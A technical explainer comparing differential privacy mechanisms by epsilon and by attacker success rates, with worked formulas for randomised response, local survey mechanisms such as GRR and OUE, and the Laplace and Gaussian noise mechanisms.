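# Comparing differential privacy mechanisms by epsilon and by attack success

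## What epsilon promises and how attack success is measured

Differential privacy (DP) is a mathematical condition that limits how much a released result computed from personal data can depend on any one person's record. A parameter, epsilon (ε), sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon means a stronger guarantee. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced the condition in 2006. The older practice of removing names from data had not reliably protected people's privacy. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (Dong, Roth and Su, 2019) describes how outsiders re-identified people in AOL search logs and a Netflix film-rating dataset. It lists Google, Apple, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau among the adopters of DP.

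Engineers, researchers and regulators also use epsilon to compare methods of releasing data, assuming that a smaller epsilon protects people better. Someone who fears an attack is worried about something more specific, for example that an outsider could work out that she took part in a medical study or recover her diagnosis. The probability that a given kind of attack succeeds is a separate quantity from epsilon. Theorems connect the two only loosely, so methods with equal epsilon can differ considerably in how much an attacker can learn from them.

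### The definition

A mechanism is a randomised algorithm that takes a dataset and releases an output. Dong and colleagues give the example of a group's average cholesterol level plus random noise. The dataset holds one record per person, and two datasets are neighbours if they differ in exactly one record. A mechanism M satisfies ε-DP if, for every pair of neighbouring datasets S and S′ and every set E of possible outputs,

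Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E].

The probabilities come only from the mechanism's random choices, so the definition assumes nothing about where the data came from. The bound holds in both directions because S and S′ are interchangeable. At ε = 0, the output has the same distribution for every dataset, so it carries no information about the data. Changing one record can multiply the probability of an outcome by at most about 2.7 at ε = 1 and by at most about 3,000 at ε = 8.

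Some analyses use another definition of neighbour, in which one dataset has one more record than the other. Replacing a record amounts to removing one and adding another, so a mechanism with a given ε under the add-or-remove definition may have an epsilon of as much as 2ε under replacement. A comparison of two epsilons has to use the same definition for both.

Randomised response, a survey technique, is one of the simplest differentially private mechanisms. A respondent has a true answer, yes or no, to one sensitive question. The mechanism reports the true answer with probability e^ε/(e^ε + 1) and the opposite answer otherwise. At ε = ln 9, about 2.2, it reports the truth 90% of the time. A reported "yes" then has probability 0.9 if the true answer is yes and 0.1 if it is no. The ratio of these probabilities is 9, which equals e^ε, the largest ratio that ε-differential privacy allows.

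Epsilon also limits how far an output can shift an attacker's beliefs. The attacker's prior is the probability he assigns to a fact about the target before seeing the output. If his prior that a record is in the data is λ, *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) gives an upper limit of σ(ε + log(λ/(1 − λ))) on his probability after seeing the output, where σ is the logistic function. Equivalently, the output can multiply his odds by at most e^ε. With ε = ln 9, a prior of 50% can rise to at most 90%, a prior of 10% to 50%, and a prior of 1% to about 8%.

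Many useful mechanisms fail the strict definition because some very unlikely outputs break the ratio. The relaxed version, (ε, δ)-DP, allows a small additive slack, delta (δ):

Pr[M(S) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(S′) ∈ E] + δ.

Practitioners usually keep δ below 1/n, where n is the number of records. It needs to be small because a mechanism that publishes the entire dataset with probability δ, and otherwise publishes nothing, satisfies the relaxed definition even with ε = 0. More generally, *Bounding Membership Inference* (2022) shows that with any δ above zero, ε and δ don't limit how often an attacker is right when he declares someone a member, if he does so only on sufficiently rare outputs. They still limit his accuracy over all outputs.

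### The membership test and its error rates

The definition has an equivalent form as a guessing game. An attacker knows two neighbouring datasets, sees one output, and must decide which of the two produced it. He can err in two ways. A false positive means that he declares the target's record present when it is absent, and a false negative means that he declares it absent when it is present. Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath (2013), in *The Composition Theorem for Differential Privacy*, prove that a mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP exactly when every possible test, on every pair of neighbouring datasets, obeys two inequalities. With FPR for the false positive rate and FNR for the false negative rate, they are:

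FPR + e^ε · FNR ≥ 1 − δ

e^ε · FPR + FNR ≥ 1 − δ

No attacker can make both errors small at once, however much he knows or computes. He can trade one against the other, and the trade-off function records the terms: for each false positive rate α, it gives the lowest false negative rate that any test can reach. An attacker who ignores the output and guesses at random gets 1 − α, and a mechanism whose trade-off function lies close to that line gives him little to work with. If all that anyone knows about a mechanism is one pair (ε, δ), the guaranteed curve is

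f(α) = max{0, 1 − δ − e^ε·α, e^(−ε)·(1 − δ − α)}.

For randomised response, the two datasets are "the answer is yes" and "the answer is no", with yes as the positive case. An attacker who believes the report has a false positive rate and a false negative rate of 0.1. If he can tolerate false positives only 1% of the time, his best strategy is to act on a random tenth of the "yes" reports, which catches 9% of the true yes answers. The resulting curve is two straight lines that meet at (0.1, 0.1). It matches the guaranteed curve for ε = ln 9 and δ = 0 everywhere, so no ε-DP mechanism with the same ε can do worse than randomised response on this test.

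Most mechanisms stay above the curve that any single (ε, δ) pair guarantees. Suppose a mechanism adds Gaussian noise to a statistic, with a standard deviation equal to the largest change that one record can make. Dong and colleagues give a formula for the smallest δ at each ε. By this formula, the mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP with the pairs (1, 0.127), (2, 0.021) and (4, 0.00005), and with a pair for every other ε. These guarantees all hold at once, and each rules out some combinations of error rates that the others allow. Dong and colleagues prove that the full collection of pairs carries the same information as the trade-off function.

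Reporting only one (ε, δ) pair can lose much of that information. Kulynych's *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ! Reporting privacy guarantees in machine learning* gives the example of a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 2 at δ = 0.00001. Based on that pair alone, an attack might achieve error rates of about 12% each. The mechanism's actual trade-off function gives error rates of about 40% each, not far from the 50% of random guessing.

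### The ceiling on membership advantage

A single figure for the attacker's success in the membership test is the membership advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. It is 0 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect attack. Humphries, Rafuse and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Membership Inference Attacks under Data Dependencies*, derive its ceiling in a few lines. Adding the two inequalities above gives (1 + e^ε)(FPR + FNR) ≥ 2(1 − δ). The true positive rate is 1 − FNR, so the advantage equals 1 − FPR − FNR, and therefore

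membership advantage ≤ (e^ε − 1 + 2δ)/(e^ε + 1).

Randomised response at ε = ln 9 has a true positive rate of 0.9 and a false positive rate of 0.1. Its advantage of 0.8 equals the upper bound, (9 − 1)/(9 + 1), so no tighter bound in terms of epsilon alone is possible. Earlier bounds were looser. Yeom and colleagues, who defined membership advantage in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017), proved a bound of e^ε − 1, which is uninformative when ε is above 0.69 because it exceeds 1. Erlingsson and colleagues later proved a tighter bound of 1 − e^(−ε)(1 − δ). At ε = 2 and δ = 0, their bound is 0.86 and the newer one is 0.76.

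With δ = 0, the guarantee allows the following:

| ε | Highest membership advantage | Highest accuracy when membership is a coin toss | Highest true positive rate at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 0.76 | 88% | 7.4% |
| ln 9 ≈ 2.2 | 0.80 | 90% | 9% |
| 8 | 0.999 | 99.97% | 99.97% |

At ε = 8 the ceiling rules out almost nothing, yet values of that size are common in machine learning, where Kulynych reports an informal convention that an epsilon below 10 is acceptable. That convention would be hard to defend if the ceiling predicted how well attacks do in practice. In *Bayesian Estimation of Differential Privacy*, Zanella-Béguelin, Wutschitz and colleagues (2022) explain that practitioners accept such values because the proven bounds cover extremely powerful attackers, including some who can see and alter the intermediate steps of training, and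 so overstate the risk from weaker ones. They write that training at an ε of about 4 cannot rule out membership inference in theory, but that budgets that large defeat attacks in many practical settings.

### Kinds of attack and the meaning of success

The definition addresses membership inference most directly, but people often fear other attacks. A census, for example, covers everybody, so an attacker learns nothing from knowing that his neighbour is in it. In attribute inference, the attacker already knows part of a person's record, such as age and postcode, and tries to infer a sensitive field. In reconstruction, he tries to recover all or a large part of the record.

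The last two terms overlap. In *SoK*, a study of synthetic tables, Golob, Pentyala and De Cock (2026) use them interchangeably for predicting all of a person's hidden fields from a few known ones. They rate this task as more consequential than membership inference, in which the attacker already knows what the record contains and tries only to learn whether the data holder used it. In federated learning, where participants train a shared model by sending updates instead of raw data, reconstruction means recovering a training example from an update. In *Bayes' capacity as a measure for reconstruction attacks in federated learning*, Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2024) note that an attacker who knows the model's architecture can recover the exact example if the updates carry no noise. They add that nobody had yet formally established differential privacy as an effective countermeasure.

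For randomised response on one yes/no answer, the distinctions between attacks disappear, because the record is a single bit and guessing which dataset produced the output is the same as reconstructing the record. The distinctions matter much more with richer records, because an attack success rate is undefined until the conditions of the attack are specified. *Attaxonomy* (Cummings, Hod and colleagues, 2024) describes the possible conditions in detail. Of these, the attacker's prior knowledge has the effect that is easiest to underestimate.

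Suppose half of a population would truthfully answer yes to the survey question. An attacker who knows only this guesses right half the time, and seeing the randomised report raises his success rate to 90%. Now suppose only 5% would answer yes. The attacker can guess "no" for everyone and be right 95% of the time without any report. A "yes" report raises the probability of a true yes to 9/28, about 32%, so his best guess is still "no" and the report doesn't improve his success rate. The mechanism and epsilon are the same in both populations, but the attacker's success rate is higher in the second, where the report didn't improve his guesses.

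Researchers therefore often subtract a baseline. In this broader sense, an attack's advantage is its success rate minus the rate the attacker could have achieved if the target had not taken part. This advantage is 40 percentage points in the first population and zero in the second. Membership advantage, the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, is 0.8 in both because it does not depend on the prior. When the prior is 50%, membership advantage is twice the gain over a coin toss.

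The protection epsilon guarantees against reconstruction also depends on the baseline. Cummings and colleagues cite a result from Balle and colleagues' work on a measure called reconstruction robustness. It concerns an attacker who knows every record but one and tries to guess the last. Seeing the output can raise his probability of success by a factor of at most e^ε. If the missing record is equally likely to be any of a million candidates, his probability of success at ε = 8 is at most about 0.3%. With only a thousand candidates, the bound exceeds 1, so it places no limit on his success.

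What the attacker can see and already knows also matters. An attacker may observe every intermediate step of a computation or only its final output, and some can only send queries to a finished model. An attacker's knowledge of the other people in the data can range from all of their records to a rough idea of the population. The formal definition assumes a strong attacker who has all records but one.

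Measured attack success also depends on the criterion. Cummings and colleagues mention the probability of an exact match, the mean squared error between guess and target, and the true positive rate at a chosen false positive rate. The same release can give an attacker much more by one criterion than by another. In the population with 5% true yes answers, the report did not help an attacker scored on overall accuracy, but it greatly helps one who wants a list of people likely to be a true yes, because it can raise the probability of a true yes from 5% to 32%.

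### Why people rank mechanisms by epsilon

Epsilon is appealing because it is a single number. In its 2023 draft guidance, NIST, the US standards agency, put epsilon at the top of a pyramid of things to check, as a numerical measure of the guarantee's strength, though it also told evaluators to examine every layer. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) is the final version. Public catalogues also give epsilon prominence. *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on the blog *Ted is writing things*, includes in its main list only projects that have published their privacy parameters. OpenDP's *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025) announced a public repository where practitioners can describe their own deployments and see others' choices.

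In machine learning, the published privacy guarantee is usually a single (ε, δ) pair. According to *Beyond the Calibration Point* (Kaissis, Kolek and colleagues, 2024), developers tune the noise until the mechanism meets a chosen pair, called the calibration point, then report that pair and use it to compare mechanisms. Comparing mechanisms by epsilon requires, at minimum, that their deltas be equal. *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) shows that a Gaussian mechanism with ε = 8 at δ = 10⁻⁹ is more private than one with ε = 6 at δ = 10⁻⁵. Unequal deltas are common because developers tend to set δ according to the size of the dataset.

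Epsilon also works as a budget, because it adds up over repeated releases. If a survey asks the same respondent the same question twice and randomises each answer independently, two reports of "yes" have probability 0.81 when the truth is yes and 0.01 when it is no. The ratio is 81, or 9 times 9, so the two epsilons of ln 9 add up to 2 ln 9. Kairouz and colleagues restate the general rule that k releases, each with (ε, δ)-DP, together satisfy (kε, kδ)-DP, even if the attacker chooses each query based on earlier answers. A data holder can set a total epsilon in advance and stop when the releases have used it up.

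Adding up the epsilons often overstates the total privacy loss. A hundred releases at ε = 0.1 and δ = 0 add up to ε = 10, but a theorem of Dwork, Rothblum and Vadhan lowers the total to about 5.9 if δ is allowed to rise to 0.00001. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) uses repeated randomised response as the mechanism that reaches the worst case under composition.

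The most important reason is that epsilon covers attackers nobody has thought of. Kairouz and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds whatever side information the attacker has. It also holds after any later processing of the output, so a better algorithm or a faster computer cannot weaken it. A measured attack success rate offers no such guarantee, since the next attack may do better.

The upper bound that Humphries and colleagues give for membership advantage applies only when members and non-members do not differ systematically. If all the members come from one hospital, an attacker can recognise likely members by traits common among that hospital's patients. In some of their experiments, such dependencies allowed perfect membership inference despite DP training. They do not treat this as a defect in differential privacy, which guarantees a limit on the effect of one record but not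 on what many related records reveal together.

The objection to ranking by epsilon is that a cap on the worst case may not put mechanisms in the same order as a particular attacker's success against them. Suppose one mechanism has ε = 1 and another has ε = 2, so that their ceilings on membership advantage are 0.46 and 0.76. An attack could reach 0.4 against the first and 0.2 against the second without breaking either bound, and a data holder worried about that attack would do better to choose the mechanism with the larger epsilon. The mismatch can be greater when the attacker wants something other than membership, because the definition bounds reconstruction only indirectly. Biswas, Dras and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing privacy notions for protection against reconstruction attacks in machine learning*, report such a mismatch in experiments with two kinds of noise. The mechanisms' original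 epsilons had different meanings, which might have explained the mismatch, so they converted both to a common (ε, δ) scale. The converted values still did not track how well each mechanism resisted reconstruction.

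## Three ways to randomise a survey answer at the same epsilon

Mechanisms with the same epsilon can give an attacker different chances of success, and a survey with one multiple-choice question is enough to show this. The setting is simple enough that the best possible attack has an exact formula, so any difference must come from the mechanisms rather than the attacker's skill.

Such surveys can use local differential privacy (local DP), in which each person randomises her own answer before sending it, so the true answer never leaves her device. In central DP, a data holder collects everyone's true records and randomises only what it publishes, so people have to trust the data holder. *Beyond Epsilon* (Gonze, Fernandes and colleagues, 2026) lists Google's Chrome browser and Gboard keyboard, Apple's operating systems and Windows 10 among the products that use local DP.

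In local DP, each respondent's dataset is a single record, her answer, so any two possible answers are neighbours. Under ε-local DP, no report can be more than e^ε times as probable for one answer as for another. Randomised response meets this condition for a yes/no question. Questions with more than two possible answers can use several mechanisms, including generalised randomised response (GRR), optimal unary encoding (OUE) and subset selection.

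### How the mechanisms work

Suppose a survey asks people which of m illnesses they have, and each person has exactly one.

Under GRR, the respondent names one illness. She names her own with probability e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1) and each of the others with probability 1/(e^ε + m − 1). With ten illnesses and ε = 2, these probabilities are 45% and 6.1%. With two possible answers, GRR is ordinary randomised response.

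Under OUE, the respondent writes her answer as a row of m bits, with a 1 for her own illness and a 0 for every other. She then randomises each bit independently. The 1 stays a 1 with probability 1/2, and each 0 becomes a 1 with probability q = 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 12% at ε = 2. She sends the whole row, which may contain several 1s or none. Two people with different illnesses start from rows that differ in two places. A sent row with a 1 in one of those places and a 0 in the other is (1 − q)/q = e^ε times as probable for one person as for the other, which is the largest ratio for any row.

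Under subset selection, the respondent sends a set of ω illnesses, where ω is the whole number nearest to m/(e^ε + 1), or 1 if that number is zero. She includes her own illness with probability ωe^ε/(ωe^ε + m − ω) and fills the remaining places at random from the other illnesses. With a hundred illnesses and ε = 2, she sends twelve, and her own is among them about half the time. Someone whose illness is in a particular set is e^ε times as likely to send that set as someone whose illness is not. When ω is 1, subset selection is the same as GRR.

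In all three mechanisms the largest ratio is exactly e^ε, so epsilon cannot tell them apart.

### The best guess from one report

The attacker sees one person's report, knows the mechanism, and initially considers all m answers equally likely. *Revisiting Locally Differentially Private Protocols* (Arcolezi and Gambs, 2025) uses this uniform prior so that the success rate depends only on the mechanism. The attacker's best strategy is to guess an answer under which the report is most probable.

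Against GRR, the attacker guesses the reported answer and is right whenever the respondent told the truth, which happens with probability e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1). Against subset selection, all the answers in the reported set are equally plausible, so he picks one at random. He is right with probability e^ε/(ωe^ε + m − ω), which is the probability that the set contains the true answer, divided by the set size ω.

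Against OUE, he picks at random among the answers marked 1, or among all m answers if the row has no 1s. There are two ways for him to be right:

- The true bit is still a 1, which happens half the time. If B of the other bits have also become 1s, he picks the right one with probability 1/(1 + B). B follows a binomial distribution with m − 1 trials and probability q, and the average of 1/(1 + B) is (1 − (1 − q)^m)/(mq). This case contributes (1 − (1 − q)^m)/(2mq).
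- The row has no 1s, which happens with probability (1 − q)^(m−1)/2, and his random guess is correct with probability 1/m. This case contributes (1 − q)^(m−1)/(2m).

If the true bit has become a 0 and another bit is a 1, his guess is always wrong. The success rate against OUE is therefore

(1 − (1 − q)^m)/(2mq) + (1 − q)^(m−1)/(2m).

With ten possible answers and ε = 2, the attacker guesses right 45% of the time against GRR and 32% against OUE. At ε = 5, the figures are 94% and 53%. Subset selection gives the same results as GRR at both values of ε, because with ten possible answers the set shrinks to a single answer once ε exceeds about 1.7.

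Guerra-Balboa, Sauer and colleagues (2026) prove in *Understanding Disclosure Risk in Differential Privacy* that, under a uniform prior, no mechanism with the same ε gives the attacker a higher success rate than GRR. Let s_j be the probability that the attacker guesses j when the truth is j. When the truth is some other answer i, local DP requires that he guess j with probability at least e^(−ε)·s_j. The probabilities of his guesses sum to 1, so s_i plus e^(−ε) times the sum of the other s_j is at most 1. Summing this inequality over all m answers shows that the average of the s_j, which is his success rate, is at most e^ε/(e^ε + m − 1). GRR reaches this limit, and OUE stays below it when there are more than two answers.

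### Why success against OUE levels off

As ε grows, GRR respondents almost always tell the truth and the attacker's success rate approaches 100%. Under OUE, a larger ε only makes false 1s rarer, and the true bit still becomes a 0 half the time. With no false 1s left, half of the rows identify the answer and half are blank, so the success rate approaches 1/2 + 1/(2m), or 55% for ten answers.

Protection varies widely between respondents around this average. In the example with ε = 5, about half of OUE rows contain exactly one 1, and the attacker can be 94% confident in those answers, the same as after a GRR report. Another 47% of rows are blank and give him no information. The attack succeeds less often against OUE because some reports reveal little, but a respondent whose row contains a single 1 has no more protection than GRR would have given her, and epsilon correctly reflects that risk.

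Lowering ε in GRR or OUE never helps an attacker, whatever his prior or goal. Gonze and colleagues prove this for OUE and cite a 2019 proof by Chatzikokolakis, Fernandes and Palamidessi for GRR. They found no obvious result of this kind for subset selection. Which of two mechanisms is safer at the same ε can depend on the value of ε. Gonze and colleagues also study symmetric unary encoding, a relative of OUE that keeps each bit with probability e^(ε/2)/(e^(ε/2) + 1) and flips it otherwise. With 50 answers, the attacker does better against OUE up to an ε of about 7, and better against the symmetric version above that. At ε = 4, he succeeds 34% of the time against OUE and 15% against the symmetric version.

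### The number of possible answers

The same epsilon also means different things for questions of different length. Under a uniform prior, an attacker without a report succeeds with probability 1/m, so his advantage against GRR is

(m − 1)(e^ε − 1) / (m(e^ε + m − 1)).

Guerra-Balboa and colleagues use a general measure called reconstruction advantage to calculate the ε that keeps this gain to 0.1. For a question with two answers, ε has to be about 0.41, and the attacker's success rate rises from 50% to 60%. For a question with a hundred answers, ε can be about 2.5, and the success rate rises from 1% to 11%.

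The two gains are equal in percentage points, but the second multiplies his chances by eleven. The harm determines which comparison matters. A fraudster who writes to everyone he believes to be ill may care about the multiple, because it determines how many of his letters reach people who are ill.

A long list of answers protects people even from an attacker who has already narrowed the possibilities to two. At ε = 2.5 with a hundred answers, a GRR report names one of his two candidates only about 12% of the time. Otherwise it leaves his odds unchanged, so his overall success rate is about 55%, compared with 92% for a two-answer question at the same ε. When the report does name one of his candidates, however, the odds shift by the full factor of e^ε, about 12. *Bayes Security* (2020) explains the difference by describing local DP as a game in which the attacker chooses the output as well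 as the pair of secrets, so epsilon describes the most revealing report, however rarely it occurs.

Long lists are common with location data. Guerra-Balboa and colleagues tested the mechanisms on taxi journeys in Porto, mapped to 3,052 points on the city's roads, and on journeys in Beijing, mapped to 5,356 points. At equal ε, the attacker gained most against GRR, less against subset selection and least against OUE. The measured gains matched the formulas, which give success rates of 49% against GRR and 31% against OUE for the Porto map at ε = 8.

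Subset selection is close to OUE when m is much larger than e^ε. Both mechanisms then include the true answer about half the time and, when they do, report it alongside roughly m/(e^ε + 1) others. The attacker's success rate is about (e^ε + 1)/(2m) against either mechanism, compared with about e^ε/m for GRR. As e^ε approaches m, subset selection becomes GRR, while OUE still omits the true answer half the time.

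### Whether lower attack success only means lower accuracy

A mechanism can always lower attack success by sending less information, so OUE's lower success rate might only reflect less accurate estimates. To estimate how common each answer is, the analyst counts the reports that support it, subtracts the number expected from false reports, and rescales the result. The estimates are correct on average, and their mean squared error measures how far they typically are from the true values.

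For a survey of n people, the variance formula that Arcolezi and Gambs give leads to these mean squared errors, averaged over the m answers:

GRR: (1/n) · [(e^ε + m − 2)/(e^ε − 1)² + (m − 2)/(m(e^ε − 1))]

OUE: (1/n) · [4e^ε/(e^ε − 1)² + 1/m]

Researchers usually drop the second term in each bracket, which is small when there are many answers. The first term grows with m for GRR but not for OUE. According to *Locally Differentially Private Frequency Estimation with Consistency* (2019), this growth in GRR's error motivated the other mechanisms. Using the shortened formulas, *AHEAD* (2021) finds that GRR is more accurate than OUE only if m − 2 is less than 3e^ε. For a hundred answers, ε must be above about 3.5.

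The table shows the results of the full formulas for a survey of 10,000 people. Each cell gives the attacker's success rate, then the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points.

| Answers | ε | GRR | Subset selection | OUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 45%, 0.71 | 45%, 0.71 | 32%, 0.91 |
| 10 | 5 | 94%, 0.11 | 94%, 0.11 | 53%, 0.36 |
| 100 | 2 | 6.9%, 1.65 | 4.2%, 0.84 | 4.2%, 0.86 |
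| 100 | 4 | 36%, 0.27 | 26%, 0.25 | 23%, 0.29 |

With ten answers, the objection is partly right. OUE is less accurate than GRR at both values of ε, and at ε = 5 its typical error is about three times as large. The missing true bits limit the analyst as well as the attacker, so the 1/m term in OUE's error remains however large ε is.

A fairer test is to add noise to GRR until its error matches OUE's. To match OUE at ε = 5, GRR needs an ε of only about 2.9, and the attacker then succeeds 68% of the time, compared with 53% against OUE. OUE's lower accuracy therefore accounts for the fall from 94% to 68%, but not for the remaining 15 points. At equal accuracy, GRR is easier to attack on average despite its smaller epsilon. GRR still protects the most exposed respondents better, because none of its reports at that ε lets the attacker be more than 68% confident, whereas half of the OUE reports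 allow 94% confidence.

With a hundred possible answers and ε = 2, the objection fails because OUE and subset selection each have about half the typical error of GRR, and the attacker also succeeds less often against them. GRR respondents rarely report their true answer, so the analyst has to rescale a weak signal. The attacker still gains from GRR because a true report names only the respondent's answer. At ε = 4, subset selection still beats GRR on both error and attack success, while OUE has the lowest attack success and a slightly larger error.

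### Choosing a mechanism by attack success and error

Arcolezi and Gambs propose choosing mechanisms by attack success and estimation error as well as by ε. They compared eight existing local mechanisms, including the three above, for questions with 25 to 10,000 possible answers and for ε from 0.1 to 10. Most of the comparison relies on formulas, which they checked by simulating the mechanisms 100 times on the ages of 48,842 people in a census dataset, with 100 possible ages. The simulations agreed closely with the formulas.

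Arcolezi and Gambs also redesigned four of the mechanisms, choosing internal settings that minimise a weighted sum of attack success and mean squared error at a fixed ε. The original designers of subset selection and OUE chose these settings, such as the size of the set, to minimise error. With a hundred answers and ε = 4, the redesigned subset selection sends seven answers instead of two. By the formulas above, this lowers the attacker's success rate from 26% to 11% and raises the typical error in a survey of 10,000 people from 0.25 to 0.33 percentage points.

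Their version of OUE raises the probability of keeping the true bit from 50% to about 82%, yet the attacker's success rate falls from 23% to 11%. To keep ε at 4, the respondent also has to turn more 0s into 1s. The average row then has between seven and eight false 1s instead of about two, which makes the true answer harder to pick out. The typical error rises from 0.29 to 0.36 percentage points.

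The loss of accuracy can be much larger at other settings. Across the range that Arcolezi and Gambs tested, the new version of subset selection kept attack success below 25%, while success against the original reached nearly 100%. But the new version's mean squared error was up to a hundred times as large, so its typical error was up to ten times as large. The choice also depends on how attack success and error are weighted. Arcolezi and Gambs weight them equally by default, but equal weights have no special meaning because one quantity is a probability and the other is a squared error per respondent. A data holder has to decide how much accuracy to give up for a given reduction in attack success.

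The study's formula for local hashing needs a correction. In local hashing, the respondent maps her answer to one of a smaller number of groups and then applies GRR to the group. Gonze and colleagues traced an error to the earlier work that supplied the formula and derived a replacement. For standard local hashing with a hundred answers and ε = 4, the old formula gives an attack success rate of 28% and the corrected one gives 23%. The redesign of local hashing therefore improves on the original by less than the old formula implies. The formulas for GRR, OUE and subset selection are unaffected.

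Arcolezi and Gambs also examined poisoning, in which fake respondents send false reports to make an answer look more common. A smaller ε makes this attack more effective because the analyst has to rescale the counts more strongly to correct for the extra noise, which also magnifies the fake reports. Suppose 5% of respondents are fake and promote an answer that 1% of people truly give. Under OUE, their formula gives an overestimate of about 10 percentage points at ε = 5 and about 25 at ε = 0.5.

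## Laplace and Gaussian noise, whose privacy curves cross

The survey mechanisms all had the same epsilon but differed in attack success. A mechanism with a much larger epsilon than another can still be slightly safer against some attackers. The Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms, the two standard ways of adding noise to a number, are an example.

Suppose a hospital publishes the number of its patients who have a certain illness, plus random noise. One person can change the true count by at most 1. The Laplace mechanism draws the noise from a distribution with density e^(−|x|/b)/(2b), which has a sharp peak at zero and tails that shrink exponentially. The Gaussian mechanism draws the noise from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Here, b and σ are both 1.

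The attacker knows the status of every patient except the target. He subtracts the cases he knows about from the published number to get a value y. This value is just the noise if the target isn't in the count, and the noise plus 1 if she is. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable y is if she is in the count than if she isn't.

With Laplace noise, the ratio is e^(|y| − |y − 1|). Its maximum is e, about 2.7, which it reaches at every y of 1 or more, so the mechanism has ε = 1 with δ = 0. With Gaussian noise, the ratio is e^(y − 1/2), which grows without limit as y increases. It is about 33 at y = 4 and 245 at y = 6.

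The difference comes from the tails. Laplace noise is only 2.7 times as likely to exceed 3 as to exceed 4, but Gaussian noise is 43 times as likely, so a very high output from the Gaussian mechanism is far more likely if the target is in the count. Because of this tail, the Gaussian mechanism fails ε-DP for every finite ε, as Su (2024) notes in *A Statistical Viewpoint on Differential Privacy*.

*Improving the Gaussian Mechanism for Differential Privacy* (2018) gives the exact condition that Gaussian noise must meet. With μ for the largest change one person can make divided by σ, and Φ for the standard normal distribution function, the smallest δ at each ε is

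δ(ε) = Φ(μ/2 − ε/μ) − e^ε · Φ(−μ/2 − ε/μ).

Here μ = 1, and the formula gives ε ≈ 4.4 at δ = 10⁻⁵. The Laplace mechanism is much better when judged by epsilon, because it has ε = 1 with δ = 0.

### Which attackers do better against which mechanism

An attacker may start out thinking that the target is equally likely to be in the count or not. His best rule against either mechanism is then to guess that she is in the count if y is above 1/2. He is wrong when the noise pushes y to the wrong side of 1/2, which happens with probability e^(−1/2)/2, or 30.3%, for Laplace noise and Φ(−1/2), or 30.9%, for Gaussian noise. The Gaussian mechanism protects slightly better against this attacker, despite its larger epsilon, because the Laplace distribution has a sharper peak. Laplace noise stays within 1/2 of zero 39.3% of the time, compared with 38.3% for Gaussian noise.

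Other attackers use a different cut-off because they care more about one kind of error. The trade-off functions cover all of them. For false positive rate α, Dong and colleagues derive the lowest false negative rate against the Laplace mechanism, which at b = 1 is

- 1 − eα, if α is below 1/(2e), about 0.18
- 1/(4eα), if α is between 1/(2e) and 1/2
- (1 − α)/e, if α is above 1/2.

For the Gaussian mechanism, it is Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − α) − 1). These formulas give the following true positive rates for the best attack:

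| False positive rate | Laplace, b = 1 | Gaussian, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.0027% | 0.055% |
| 0.1% | 0.27% | 1.8% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 9.2% |
| 5% | 13.6% | 26.0% |
| 30% | 69.3% | 68.3% |
| 50% | 81.6% | 84.1% |

The curves cross at false positive rates of about 24% and 39%. Between those rates, the attacker does slightly better against Laplace noise. At all other rates, the attacker does better against Gaussian noise, and the relative gap is large when the false positive rate is very low.

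An attacker who wants a short list of near-certain cases works at those low rates. Suppose he attacks many targets, each with a 10% chance of being in the count, and accuses only those whose y is above 3. Against Gaussian noise, he catches 2.3% of the people who are in the count and falsely accuses 0.13% of the others, so about 65% of his accusations are right. No rule for choosing whom to accuse can make more than 23% of his accusations right against Laplace noise.

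de Fondeville (2026), in *Balancing the privacy-utility trade-off*, describes this difference with a quantity borrowed from epidemiology, the relative disclosure risk. It is the largest factor by which a positive test result can multiply the attacker's prior probability. Under ε-DP the factor is at most e^ε. For the Gaussian mechanism it grows without limit as the false positive rate approaches zero, although the attacker never becomes completely certain. De Fondeville calls this a graceful failure and suggests considering only false positive rates above some small value. With σ = 1, his formula gives a factor of 9.2 if that value is 1% and 18 if it is 0.1%.

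The comparison so far favours the Laplace mechanism in one respect, because at b = 1 its noise has a variance of 2, twice that of the Gaussian noise. Matching the Gaussian mechanism's variance requires lowering b to about 0.71, which raises ε to about 1.4. An attacker with even prior odds then errs 24.7% of the time against Laplace noise, compared with 30.9% against Gaussian noise. Laplace noise still protects better at a 1% false positive rate, where the attacker's true positive rate is 4.1%, compared with 9.2% against Gaussian noise. The curves still cross at equal variance, but the Gaussian mechanism's advantage in the middle of the curves is much larger than at b = 1.

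### Blackwell's theorem

A theorem that David Blackwell proved in the early 1950s identifies when one mechanism is less private than another for every attacker. In the version that Dong and colleagues use, mechanism A's trade-off function lies on or below mechanism B's everywhere exactly when some randomised procedure can turn A's output into B's without access to the data. Anyone who holds A's output can then imitate B, so any attack that works against B also works against A. In this case A Blackwell dominates B, which means that A is more informative and so less private.

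Kaissis and colleagues state the condition in three equivalent forms:

- At every false positive rate, A's lowest false negative rate is no higher than B's.
- At every ε, the smallest δ for which A satisfies (ε, δ)-DP is no lower than B's.
- At every prior, the attacker's lowest probability of error against A is no higher than against B.

The second form compares privacy profiles, which give δ as a function of ε. The third form compares Bayes error functions. If λ is the attacker's prior probability that the target is in the data and f is the trade-off function, the Bayes error is

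R(λ) = the minimum over α of (1 − λ)α + λf(α).

The Laplace and Gaussian mechanisms fail the condition in all three forms. Their trade-off functions cross, as the table shows. Their privacy profiles also cross, because the Laplace mechanism satisfies (ε, δ)-DP even at values of ε below 1, as *Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2018) points out. At b = 1, the required δ for these values is 1 − e^((ε − 1)/2). This is 0.393 at ε = 0, compared with 0.383 for the Gaussian mechanism, but 0.221 at ε = 0.5, compared with 0.238. The order changes at about ε = 0.33.

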